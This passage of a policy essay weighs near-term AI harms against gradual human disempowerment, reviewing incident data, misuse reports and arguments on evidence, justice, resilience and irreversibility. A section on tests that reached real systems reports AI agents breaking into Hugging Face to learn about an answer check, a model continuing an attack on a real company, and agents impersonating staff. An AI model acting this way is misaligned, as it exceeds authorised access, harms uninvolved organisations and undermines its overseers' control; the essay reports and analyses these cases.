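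The gap between researchers and incidents is largest for socioeconomic and environmental harm, at 18% for researchers and 4% for incidents. Rao and colleagues consider the researchers forward-looking, because harms to whole systems take longer to appear and are harder to trace. They may well be right, but the same gap would appear if researchers had overestimated these harms, and we can't tell from incident data which explanation is correct. Incident counts should eventually rise if the harms are only slow to appear, but even severe harms could leave the counts low if journalists can't see them.

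### What companies report about misuse

AI companies see some misuse that never reaches the news, because it happens on their own systems. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven areas: hacking, fraud, influence campaigns, surveillance, dangerous biological work, the development of conventional weapons, and distillation, which means using one model's outputs to train another.

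CyberScoop (2026) reported that the cases included a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations and a group of Chinese undergraduates who produced tools for breaking into software. Anthropic concluded that AI has removed the skill advantage that state-sponsored hackers had over lone criminals. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) adds that Anthropic linked cases to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen, and accused the Chinese AI companies Moonshot and DeepSeek, among others, of copying its models.

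These cases are good evidence that particular kinds of misuse happen, and Anthropic can describe how they worked in more detail than a journalist could. They are much weaker evidence of how common misuse is. In a separate analysis, Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. With twice as many investigators, it might have banned far more accounts even if the amount of crime had been the same. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* adds that company figures mix harms that occurred with harms the company prevented.

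Companies also choose what counts as misuse. Anthropic lists distillation partly because it threatens the company's business, although a copied model might also lack the original's safeguards. A bank that replaces its loan officers with Claude breaks no rule, so no investigator would look into it, and more detailed misuse reports would still omit it.

### When models under test reached real systems

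Until 2026, the case for worrying about loss of control relied mostly on forecasts, theory and laboratory experiments. Then several AI models broke into real organisations' computer systems during tests run by the models' developers.

In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot", according to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), which summarises METR's investigation of about 1,200 agents. METR found that the agents had broken in to learn about a check on their answers that OpenAI never ran. Automated monitors that read the models' reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach, but OpenAI wasn't running them during the test.

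Anthropic disclosed similar incidents. In one, according to the AI Incident Database, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a real company with the same web address as a fictional target and got into a database of the company's live data. Over four runs, the model continued its attack after recognising that the target was probably real.

People disagreed about how much to blame the test and how much the model. MINT Research's *Agents and AI Security* (2026) reports that Anthropic faulted a setup that told Claude it had no internet access when it did. Tim Hua replied on the forum LessWrong that the models had rationalised their actions, and urged Anthropic to examine the models' internal states before deciding what they had believed. In September, Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

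Both explanations can be true. The faulty setup was an operational failure by people, and the model also failed by continuing to attack a target that was probably real.

Because of these incidents, loss of control now has an operational record. An editor can answer yes to all five of the AIID's questions, because there is a date, a model, a victim and a detailed account. Regulators can ask why the monitors were off, and insurers can ask what the damage cost. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) placed three of the incidents at Level 2 on its scale of loss-of-control risk.

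The recorded incidents meet only part of the definition, however. The models did unauthorised things, but as far as anyone has reported, the developers could still stop them. A loss of control that is difficult or impossible to reverse is still a forecast.

Whether a failure is recorded also depends on how well developers isolate their tests. Atherton and McGregor normally exclude errors that stay inside testing. If the internet connection had been switched off, the same model might have attacked the fictional company just as persistently, but no incident would have been recorded. Fewer entries in a year could therefore mean safer models or just better-isolated tests. Entries have continued. In late October, agents in an outside firm's safety tests tried to exploit the website of the research group Epoch AI and impersonated its staff. This was recorded as incident 1828.

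The Loss of Control Observatory, which the UK government's AI Security Institute funds, keeps a broader count that is rising quickly. It recorded more than 300 cases in July 2026, nearly twice as many as in June, and over 1,600 in the year to that point, according to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026). But the count includes cases where an AI system lied or ignored an instruction. An agent that deletes emails after its user tells it to stop would count, even though the user can still unplug the computer. Part of the rise may come from more people using agents and more people looking for such cases.

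The OECD's monitor covered the same news in *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) but filed the entire surge as a single incident, so 300 cases in one record can be one case in another.

### Measuring a harm that has no event

To detect a gradual loss of human influence, researchers have to measure a trend instead of waiting for an incident. Several kinds of data come close to measuring this trend, but each covers only part of the theory of Kulveit and colleagues.

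*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, examined about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs of disempowerment, meaning that the AI distorts a person's beliefs, values or actions. Some users accepted false beliefs that Claude had endorsed and then acted on them, for example by ending a relationship or confronting supposed conspirators. Others sent personal messages that Claude had written and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations had a severe potential for disempowerment, but at that rate a service with 100 million conversations a day could have tens of thousands of them daily.

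The study found no confirmed cases of Claude distorting a user's values, but a case counted as confirmed only if the user recognised the harm during the conversation. A user whose values had changed might not see any harm.

This is direct evidence that AI can weaken individuals' control over their own lives, and it bears on Kulveit's worry that AI will shape what people want. But it provides little evidence about institutions. People's chats with Claude wouldn't show a bank's automated lending. They also wouldn't show a government's declining need for its citizens, which could happen even if every citizen had a healthy relationship with their chatbot.

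A steep fall in the share of income that goes to workers would be good evidence that people were losing the influence that comes from being needed. But the share also depends on trade, union strength and the market power of large companies, and in the US it fell by several percentage points in the 2000s, long before generative AI. It could also fall too late, because a bank might keep paying its loan officers for years after they had stopped making any real decisions.

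*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses records from a large US payroll company to compare employment in jobs that are more and less exposed to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs, such as software development and customer service, employment had fallen by about 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed jobs. Employment of older workers in the same jobs held up much better.

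That pattern resembles the one at the bank, where nobody is dismissed but staff who leave aren't replaced. Hiring data can therefore reveal a change that layoff statistics would miss. They can't show that AI caused all of it, since interest rates and earlier over-hiring also affected technology firms. They also don't measure influence, since a bank with a full staff of loan officers who approve everything might be less able to overrule its system than a bank with half as many who review its decisions.

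AI companies can estimate how much of their own research their models do or lead. Anthropic has told investors that its share is increasing. This share measures how much work people have delegated, not how much control they have lost. Suppose models lead half the projects at two laboratories. At the first, researchers reject a fifth of the models' results and could take over any project within a week. At the second, they reject almost nothing and no longer understand the code. The share is 50% at both, but only the second has a problem. Even there, the figure would describe a few thousand unusually well-informed people in one industry, so nobody could infer from it whether a country's voters were losing influence.

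None of these measures shows whether people could still manage without AI, or change its decisions, if they wanted to. Mengesha and colleagues offer a template for framing that question, "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?", where S is who is at risk, O is what exposes them, R is the harm to count and T is the period. For the bank, the question might be "Among banks that use AI to recommend loans, how many per year could not process a normal week's applications without it?"

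That question can be answered with a count, even though the harm can't be tied to a date. A banking supervisor could get the count by telling a sample of banks to switch their systems off for a week as a drill. The drill would cost money and annoy customers, and some banks would prepare for it. It also wouldn't work for culture or elections, where there is nothing to switch off. In such cases, Mengesha and colleagues recommend that analysts abstain and label the trend "unclassifiable" when their plausible estimates differ by more than a factor of 100, so that nobody mistakes missing data for an absence of harm.

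## The case for ranking near-term harms higher

The most obvious reason to rank near-term harms higher is that they leave records, while gradual disempowerment mostly doesn't. Other reasons concern what policy can achieve, what people owe to victims, how to act when nobody can predict AI's effects, and who gains from talk of catastrophe. Most people who give these reasons are responding to warnings about a sudden AI takeover or human extinction. Their arguments don't necessarily apply to gradual disempowerment, and some of the arguments support taking it more seriously.

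AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates how automated systems affect people, makes several of these arguments in a September 2025 position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) write that the organisation takes short-term, mid-term and long-term risks seriously, but they reject AGI as the sole focus. They mainly criticise longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate today's decisions. They think work on present accountability and long-term safety could inform each other, but not while one side treats extinction as categorically more important than any present harm.

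### Evidence

Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University and Sayash Kapoor give the fullest version of the argument from evidence in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). It goes roughly like this:

1. A government must be able to justify a policy to the people who bear its costs.
2. A probability can justify a policy only if it comes from similar past cases or from a reliable model.
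3. Estimates of existential risk from AI come from neither.
4. Governments therefore shouldn't base policy on those estimates.

This supports ranking near-term harms first only if officials can also justify acting on them, which is often true. A minister can defend a rule on cloned voices with police reports and bank losses, but could defend a rule against AI takeover only by citing somebody's judgement.

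People who forecast AI catastrophes have no data comparable to what car insurers and astronomers use, and their estimates vary widely. Insurers can look at past accidents, and two insurers with different data might disagree by about 20%. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but they can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts. In a forecasting tournament published in 2023, the middle half of the AI experts put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at anywhere from 0.25% to 12%. The median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record on other questions, put it at 0.38%.

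A good record isn't enough to decide whom to believe, because forecasters can exaggerate tiny risks and still score well. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true odds of everything and another who gives the same odds but never goes below 1%. They calculate that, under a common scoring rule, it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to show reliably which is better if the two predict different events. If they predicted the same events, something like 100,000 would be enough, but hardly anyone makes that many.

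In a later essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk "speculative" if the true risk might be zero and further research could settle the matter. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 until more measurements resolved the question. They consider nuclear war non-speculative because more observation probably wouldn't settle how likely it is. They see catastrophic misalignment as by far the most speculative AI risk.

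The AI Futures Project, a group that expects very fast AI progress, disputes this distinction in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Forecasters disagree about nuclear war too, and two skilled groups once gave tenfold different estimates of the yearly risk of dying in one. In early March 2020, some commentators doubted that COVID-19 would become a global disaster because that forecast depended on unproven assumptions about how the virus would spread. The AI Futures Project mainly objects that people who are very uncertain about a danger often act as if they were sure they were safe.

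The arithmetic supports that complaint. If there is a 90% chance that a risk is zero and a 10% chance that it is 0.1%, the overall risk is 0.01%. Suppose the disaster would cost $100 trillion and a new rule would halve its probability. The rule would save $5 billion on average if the risk were 0.01%, and $500 billion if it were 1%. A rule that costs $1 billion is worth having in either case. If it costs $50 billion, the decision depends on whose guess the government believes, and Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for justification is strong, especially if the costs fall mainly on people who reject the forecast.

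In *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus defends the use of probabilities, arguing that published forecasts let people track who has been right about AI progress and can complement other tools such as scenario planning. This is a good reason to collect forecasts, but a record on AI progress wouldn't show who is right about extinction.

The evidence argument supports ranking near-term harms higher only while the evidence for a long-run risk is thin, and mainly when the proposed remedy is expensive. Gradual disempowerment partly fits this description. Its end state has no past cases to count, but researchers can already measure some of the early steps. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves define a speculative risk as one that more observation could resolve, and astronomers responded to the asteroid YR4 by pointing more telescopes at it.

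### Tractability and feedback

Safeguards against near-term harms can be easier to test and improve. A bank that wants to stop customers from sending money to criminals who use cloned voices could show half of them one warning and half another, and find out within a month which prevents more fraud. If neither works, it can try something else. Researchers can test parts of a safeguard against an AI takeover in a laboratory, but they can't watch it fail against a real takeover and then improve it.

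The premise of the general argument is that effort should go where it prevents the most harm. People can test and correct policies against present harms, whereas policies against distant harms may go wrong for years before anyone notices. The same effort will therefore usually achieve more against present harms. Narayanan and Kapoor's account of phishing fits this argument. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training became effective over decades of use against human attackers, and defenders can adapt them to attackers who use AI.

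The best reply is that delay can make a problem much harder to solve. The AI Futures Project gives the example of antibiotics, which doctors prescribed too freely for decades until some bacteria resisted almost all of them. Early restraint would have shown few results, but it would have been far easier than finding new drugs now. The group concedes that early action against a remote risk is less likely to succeed, and that people should discount its benefits accordingly. It still thinks some basic precautions are worth taking.

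Present harms are also not always tractable. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast cars, where people can usually trace an injury to a faulty product, with social media, where research on harm remains inconclusive and regulators have been slow to act. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, complains that press coverage of doomsday overshadows the fact that "our public interest regulators no longer function". If Bode is right, a well-documented harm could continue for years because nobody can enforce the remedy. That would be a reason to repair the regulators, which would also be needed for long-run risks.

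Tractability therefore favours near-term harms only when the long-run risk lacks a workable remedy. In the earlier worked example, a cheap rule that kept some human loan officers at every bank did more good than a programme that halved fraud. The tractability argument is strongest against spending on sudden takeover, which offers the fewest chances to learn from mistakes. Gradual disempowerment offers many more. For example, a regulator could impose the loan officer rule on ten banks, leave ten others alone, and after two years put all twenty through a drill without AI. This would test whether the rule preserved the banks' ability to operate without AI, though not whether it preserved people's influence over a whole country.

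### Justice

The families whom Dutch officials wrongly accused of benefits fraud had names, debts and a grievance against a particular government. Arguments about justice start from people like them. Loi and colleagues don't write the argument out formally, but its steps are fairly clear:

1. AI systems are violating the rights of identifiable people now.
2. Benefits elsewhere can't simply outweigh a violation of a basic right.
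3. Expected-value calculations treat such violations as one more cost, which a large enough hypothetical disaster will always exceed.
4. Governments should therefore protect these people first, whatever the calculation says.

This is the only argument that supports ranking some near-term harms higher in general. It would still hold if we had better evidence about the future or found a cheap way to prevent extinction. But it covers only near-term harms that involve somebody's rights, such as those from a discriminatory benefits system, so it doesn't apply to a chatbot going offline for an afternoon.

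Loi and colleagues particularly criticize calculations that include nearly endless future generations, because even a 1% chance of affecting so many people outweighs anything that happens only to people today. This is a reasonable objection to strong versions of longtermism, but the case for worrying about catastrophe doesn't depend on those generations. A 1% chance of killing everyone alive now amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, so someone who gave no weight to people born after 2026 could still rank extinction near the top.

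A defender of long-run priorities can also argue that it matters little whether anyone can name the victims. A law requiring fire escapes protects people nobody can identify in advance, yet few would call it less just than compensating the victims of last year's fire. Many of the people who would lose influence under gradual disempowerment are also already alive, such as a 25-year-old loan officer who will still be of working age in thirty years.

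Still, people who have already been wronged have a claim that possible future victims lack, because somebody owes them an explanation, a correction or compensation for what happened. A court can usually hear that claim without first deciding how it compares with the risk of extinction. The argument therefore supports a minimum commitment to these people better than it supports a full ranking of risks. A government should meet its duties to people whose rights AI systems have violated, and then decide how to divide the rest of its money and attention.

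Concern for justice is also a reason to take long-run risks seriously. Loi and colleagues want AlgorithmWatch to focus on democratic legitimacy and on imbalances of power between companies, governments and communities. They also suggest that longtermists neglect a slow route to collapse, in which rights violations erode democracy, countries then fail to coordinate, and nobody can deal with later threats. They admit that this idea needs more research. It is no better documented than misalignment, so anyone who rejects AI takeover for lack of evidence should have similar doubts about this route. Still, the possibility means that AlgorithmWatch's values give it good reason to care about people losing their influence, even though its paper doesn't use the term "gradual disempowerment".

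### Resilience

*AI as Normal Technology* is probably the best-known alternative to the view that superintelligence is coming soon. "Normal" doesn't mean trivial, since Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity. They mean that people should treat it like other powerful technologies, whose effects depend on how institutions adopt them. Their argument for resilience runs as follows:

1. AI causes harm when people deploy it, and organisations adopt new technology slowly in high-stakes work.
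2. This leaves many chances to intervene after a model exists.
3. Nobody can reliably predict AI's effects on society, and a policy built for one imagined future may make another future worse.
4. Governments should therefore prefer measures that limit damage whichever future arrives.

The third step is a serious obstacle to compromise. Suppose a government licenses only three companies to build powerful AI. Officials would then have only three companies to watch, which helps if the main danger is a superintelligence. But the policy would also help those companies use AI to gain power over others, which makes things worse if that is the main danger. Releasing models openly has the opposite advantages and drawbacks.

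Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend starting with "no regret" policies, which would help in either case. These include protecting the free press and fair labour markets, hiring more technical experts into government, building early warning systems and protecting whistleblowers. They also cautiously favour competition and open models, but admit that these might make a superintelligence harder to control.

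Narayanan and Kapoor write that if AI is normal technology, systemic risks such as inequality, mass job losses, concentration of power and democratic backsliding become "far more important" than catastrophic ones. Several of these systemic risks are parts of gradual disempowerment. The resilience argument therefore ranks some of the slow loss of human influence above sudden takeover, and it gives no particular reason to rank fraud or service failures above that slow loss. Unlike Kulveit and colleagues, however, Narayanan and Kapoor think these systemic risks are extremely serious but unlikely to be existential.

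The AI Futures Project disputes the first step, arguing that the boldest users, not the most careful, determine how fast AI spreads. Hospitals were slow to adopt official prediction tools, but 76% of doctors in one survey had used ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. The group also expected AI to start improving itself within two to ten years of 2025, and it doubts that defences designed for ordinary criminals would stop a far more capable adversary.

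Events in 2026 have damaged part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case. They argued that a badly misaligned system would fail in less important settings before anyone trusted it with consequential decisions. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did fail in a test, as they predicted, but the attack harmed a real company. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) responded in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, which they presented as a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities.

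They have also changed their emphasis on recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that produces better AI. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, they said they had barely discussed it because better technical design couldn't remove the obstacles outside the laboratory. In July 2026, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) defended the framework as correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement as an example. In November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a research organisation that will measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. They still expect human and organisational change to set the pace, and report that expert reviewers rejected research papers written by frontier AI agents.

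The exception Narayanan concedes would matter little if self-improvement were remote, but Anthropic announced in November that it had met its own threshold for accelerated AI research. Although the announcement doesn't prove that a discontinuity is coming, it does mean that policymakers can't treat the exception as a technicality.

Narayanan and Kapoor's policy advice has held up better than their forecast. *AI is Not Normal Technology* rejects the idea that AI is merely a new tool, but suggests that their policy conclusions may be right, because defences have to keep up with attackers who use AI. Kapoor and colleagues now write that resilience "must become central" and that institutions need serious reform. In the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor regretted not making it clearer that resilience matters for diffuse risks as well as catastrophes.

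Slow adoption doesn't refute the theory of gradual disempowerment, however, because the theory doesn't depend on fast adoption. If banks take 30 years to replace their loan officers instead of five, people have longer to notice and object, but they could end up in the same position. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi raise an objection that does apply to the outcome. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), they deny that AGI holds out the promise of a "truly post-human bureaucracy". If they are right, states would still need people to run them, and those people would keep some influence.

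Part of the resilience programme could make the problem worse. Narayanan and Kapoor want defenders to adopt AI, for example to find flaws in their own software before attackers do. That is sensible for security, but a ministry that can no longer protect its computers without AI is more dependent on it. A resilience plan designed to address gradual disempowerment as well would also pay for people who could do the work if the AI system failed or somebody switched it off.

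### Corporate interest

In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies called for a slowdown in AI development, which they warned could threaten humanity. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) finds the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. Lennard calls talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms", but doesn't claim to know what the executives believe.

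According to the argument from corporate interest, governments should discount warnings of distant catastrophe and give priority to harms that independent people have documented. AI companies, on this view, benefit when the public worries about such a catastrophe, because the worry makes their products sound powerful, distracts from current harms and may produce rules that only large firms can afford to follow. The argument also depends on these companies having a great deal of influence over which risks people discuss. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, even calls extinction by AI a story "imposed by the AI industry itself".

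Loi and colleagues add that companies can comfortably discuss extinction risk because it doesn't threaten their near-term profits. The language used to describe AI can also help companies. In *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, Sinha (2026) describes President Trump telling the United Nations that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins, and argues that such terms misdirect public concern and derail law and policy.

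Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, gives the most thorough reply. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, over half put the chance of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" at 10% or more. Dario Amodei was debating the danger of superintelligence in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed. Several researchers have left AI companies to warn the public, and some gave up or risked millions of dollars in shares.

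This makes a deliberate plot very unlikely, but it is weaker evidence that the warnings are true. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, accepts that the insiders are sincere but still sees no reason to believe them. Academics may share some of the insiders' biases, since people who think AI will change the world are more likely to study it. The survey question also combined extinction with disempowerment, so the answers don't show how many researchers were thinking of a sudden takeover.

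The claim that warnings cost companies nothing is also doubtful. Lennard mentions that AI stocks fell while the executives were issuing their warnings, and Anthropic's share filing lists public backlash and new regulation as risks to the business.

A better version of the argument concerns the effects of regulation. If a licence to build AI cost $50 million a year, a company worth $500 billion could easily afford it, while a start-up with 20 employees would close. That would concentrate the market even if everyone who supported the licence was sincere. But this objection applies to a particular kind of rule, and California's SB 53 avoids most of the problem by putting its main duties on large developers.

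Knowing who benefits from a warning is useful mainly when people can't check the warning itself, so this argument supports prioritizing near-term harms only while evidence about the long run is thin. Even then, it is a reason to look for independent evidence and doesn't show that the risk is small. Researchers have tested the separate question of whether warnings about catastrophe draw public attention away from present harms.

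Anyone who corrects for corporate interest should, however, give gradual disempowerment somewhat more weight than AI companies do. The companies are likely to say too little about this risk because they profit when employers replace people with their models. They have much more reason to publicise the risk of a dramatic takeover, which they can offer to prevent with better technology.

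## The case against ranking near-term harms higher

Most arguments for ranking the slow loss of human influence at least as high as near-term harms concern how long the harm would last and how many years people have left to prevent it. Records of near-term harms show how much damage AI has already done, but they can't show either of these.

### Stakes

The best-known argument comes from philosophers who study existential risk:

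1. A permanent catastrophe harms everyone who lives after it, as well as the people alive at the time.
2. The number of people still to come could be enormous.
3. Even a tiny reduction in the chance of such a catastrophe would therefore prevent more harm, on average, than ending most temporary harms.
4. A permanent loss of human influence would be a catastrophe of this kind.
5. Governments should therefore rank it above harms that eventually end.

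*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) quantifies the second and third steps. If the Earth can support a billion people for another billion years, and each lives for about a century, 10 quadrillion lives are still to come. Lowering the risk of losing them by a millionth of a percentage point, or 1 in 100 million, would then be worth 100 million lives.

The fourth step requires a value judgement. *The precipice* (Ord, 2020) counts a world with "civilization intact, but locked into a terrible form" as an existential catastrophe. People living comfortably under institutions they couldn't steer might not call their world terrible. Kulveit and colleagues think even such a comfortable world would be an enormous loss, because people could no longer direct resources towards ends they had chosen. Someone who thought this future was 90% as good as a free one would consider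 it a tenth as bad as extinction, which is still a vast loss by Bostrom's arithmetic.

The main objection is that this arithmetic lets very small probabilities dominate every decision. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but works only 99.9% of the time. Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and the chance that the ticket works by 0.999. Each swap looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them the ticket has less than one chance in a billion trillion of working, and the person dies that night.

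Refusing to act on tiny chances of huge outcomes also causes problems. Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of choice under uncertainty must accept one of three unattractive results. It must give up a sure benefit for a minuscule chance of a huge one, turn down an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny extra risk, or deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) develops a rule that sets a threshold for long shots based on how uncertain the chooser already is about everything else. *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) argues that people can put the mathematics aside when it leads to absurd results, as they have for most of history.

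But gradual disempowerment may not involve such extreme odds. If we guess that its chance is 5%, and that a government programme could remove a hundredth of that, the programme would have a 1-in-2,000 chance of preventing it. Governments act on chances this small. Asteroids more than a kilometre across hit the Earth about once in 600,000 years, which is a 1-in-6,000 chance per century, and the US Congress funded a $70 million survey to find them.

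Thorstad (2021), in *The scope of longtermism*, treats that survey as an unusual case in which benefits to the far future plausibly outweighed everything else. Thorstad puts the survey's cost at about $7 per expected future life, assuming 10 trillion future lives and a one-in-a-million chance that an undetected strike would cause extinction. But that figure seems to leave out the 1-in-6,000 chance of a strike. Including it raises the cost to about $42,000 a life, more than the several thousand dollars Thorstad gives for the best present-day charities. With Bostrom's 10 quadrillion future lives, the cost falls to $42. So whether the survey is a better use of money than those charities can depend entirely on a guess about how many people will ever live.

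Bostrom's total also assumes that humanity will survive for a very long time once it gets through the present danger. He reports that researchers typically put existential risk this century at 10% to 20%. If it stayed at 10% in every later century, humanity would last about ten centuries on average, and cutting the risk by a millionth of a percentage point would save around 100 lives instead of 100 million. *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term* (Friederich, 2025) cites later work by Thorstad for the point that the argument works only if people today can reduce the risk both significantly and lastingly. The same condition applies to human influence, since protecting it this decade is worth much less if people would lose it in the next one anyway.

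### Irreversibility and option value

An argument from irreversibility doesn't need such large numbers:

1. If people can repair a harm later, waiting costs them the damage done in the meantime.
2. If they can't, waiting may cost them all the damage the harm will ever do.
3. People will know more later, both about AI and about what they want from it, so it is valuable to keep choices open until then.
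4. A loss of influence could become permanent, whereas people can stop or compensate for most frauds, errors and service failures.
5. Governments should therefore act on the loss of influence first, even if it is less certain.

Economists call the benefit in the third step option value. Suppose a country's banks have stopped hiring loan officers, and the government must decide whether to keep training them. Ten more years of training would cost $10 billion. There is a 20% chance that by then the country will need people who can lend without AI, and it will lose $100 billion if nobody is left to teach the work. Training is therefore worth $20 billion on average, twice what it costs. But if the country could rebuild the skills later for $30 billion, training now would be worth only $6 billion, and the government should stop paying for it. The probability is the same in both cases, so the decision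 depends on the cost of reversing the loss.

Bostrom argues that humanity may be badly confused about what is valuable, so it should preserve its ability to find out and to steer the future accordingly. A loss of human influence would remove the ability to steer even if everyone survived.

The fourth step is the weak one because nobody has shown that the loss of human influence would be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* assesses the loss separately from the chance of reversing it, because people who have very little influence could still regain it. Evidence that banks depend on AI would help assess the loss, but not whether people could reverse it.

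The effects of large shocks also fade more often than people expect. Thorstad reports that Hiroshima and Nagasaki had returned to their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. Half a century after the American bombing of Japan and Vietnam, researchers found no statistically significant differences in population, poverty or consumption between the places hit hardest and those hit least.

That is only modest comfort here, because people rebuilt those places, and both countries needed them to. The few effects that may have lasted for centuries mostly involve customs and institutions, such as lower social trust in the parts of Africa that the slave trade hit hardest. A change in how a society runs may therefore last longer than bomb damage, although Thorstad notes that other researchers dispute many of these findings.

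Some near-term harms are also irreversible. A person who dies after a chatbot encourages suicide can't be compensated, so irreversibility is no reason to rank a loss of human influence above that death, though it is a reason to rank both above the theft of $200,000.

### Lead time and the Collingridge dilemma

People also need time to respond:

1. Laws, training and monitoring take years to set up.
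2. A slow loss of influence may become obvious only when little time is left to reverse it.
3. A government that waits for obvious harm will therefore finish too late.
4. It should begin before the harm shows.

Suppose the last experienced loan officers at a country's banks will retire in 2034. A law requiring banks to keep some loan officers would take three years to pass, and a new officer would take seven years to train. If the government started in 2026, the first replacements would finish training in 2036, two years after the last officers who could teach them had retired. In 2026, though, nothing would look wrong. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the same worry about armed forces, where people might not notice small decreases in control until they had already given up their authority.

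David Collingridge argued in 1980 that a technology is easiest to control when people know least about its effects. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes the first half of his dilemma, "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". The second half is that by the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive.

A bank in its first year with a lending system could cancel the contract, but it would have no evidence that it should. Fifteen years later the evidence might be clear, but the bank would no longer have its loan officers, their training courses or its old procedures. Customers' habits would also make it harder to go back, according to *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026), because people build their routines around a technology and resist losing it.

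Both sides of the ranking dispute draw on part of the dilemma. People who favour early action point out that change is still easy, and their opponents point out that nobody yet knows which change to make. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) favours acting early when harms can cascade. It compares AI to a pandemic, where closing borders works best before anyone has complete information and may achieve little once the disease is everywhere. The comparison fits gradual disempowerment less well, because epidemiologists had seen many earlier outbreaks and knew roughly what closing a border would do.

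Early action can also be wasted. *Why do we need social singularity?* notes that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled before AI could do most jobs, institutions would still need people, and a country's heavy spending on preserving human skills would prove unnecessary.

Early action could also backfire, which would be worse. Friederich argues that this is a systematic problem with attempts to shape the distant future, because they work through long chains of interacting causes. Cutting nuclear stockpiles could make war more likely if a weaker ability to retaliate made a first strike more tempting. Careful AI developers who race to stay ahead of reckless ones could bring about dangerous systems sooner. The charity evaluator GiveWell was able to study whether giving out malaria nets made mosquitoes resistant to insecticide or damaged local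 markets, but nobody can check a century-long plan that way. Thorstad adds that historians still can't say whether Rome's destruction of Carthage was good or bad for the world today.

Policies meant to preserve human influence could also backfire. A rule that every bank must employ loan officers might drive borrowers to an online lender that employs none. Kulveit and colleagues warn that taxing AI companies to pay citizens could make the citizens depend on the state. Bostrom warns that governments could use speculative dangers to justify oppressive security agencies, and such an agency, if run with AI, would lead fairly directly to disempowerment.

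Even a well-meant early law can commit institutions to the wrong path. The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* raises this concern about the EU's AI Act, which it says may be premature. It also notes that the Act does not cover labour market disruption or the concentration of power. The EU may therefore have acted too early on some risks and not at all on two that matter for human influence.

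Collingridge didn't think the dilemma was hopeless. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes two ways out: keep rules flexible enough to change as knowledge improves, or study early on which futures a technology might lead to. A legislature could require banks to keep loan officers for five years and let the rule lapse unless annual drills showed the officers were useful. If the rule failed, the harm would be limited and the country would have learned something. But lobbyists can also get flexible rules removed more easily, and the banks would have five years to prepare.

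The lead-time argument is therefore a good reason for measurement, drills and temporary rules, which do little harm if the theory is wrong, but a weak reason for a large permanent programme, whose effects nobody can yet predict. The dilemma also applies to near-term harms. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) reports that many risks of generative AI became apparent only after companies had deployed it widely.

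### Neglect

The argument from neglect is that a government should give gradual disempowerment more attention than the size of the problem alone would justify, because few people are working on it. An extra researcher or dollar usually achieves more on a neglected problem, since nobody has yet tried the obvious ideas. Gradual disempowerment is neglected because no company or agency is accountable for it.

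Bostrom explains that existential risks stay neglected because safety from them is a global public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they helped to pay for it. Suppose a country with 1% of the world's population could prevent $500 billion of worldwide harm by spending $10 billion. Its share of the benefit would be about $5 billion, so a government that looked after only its own citizens would refuse. People who aren't born yet would also benefit, but they can't pay.

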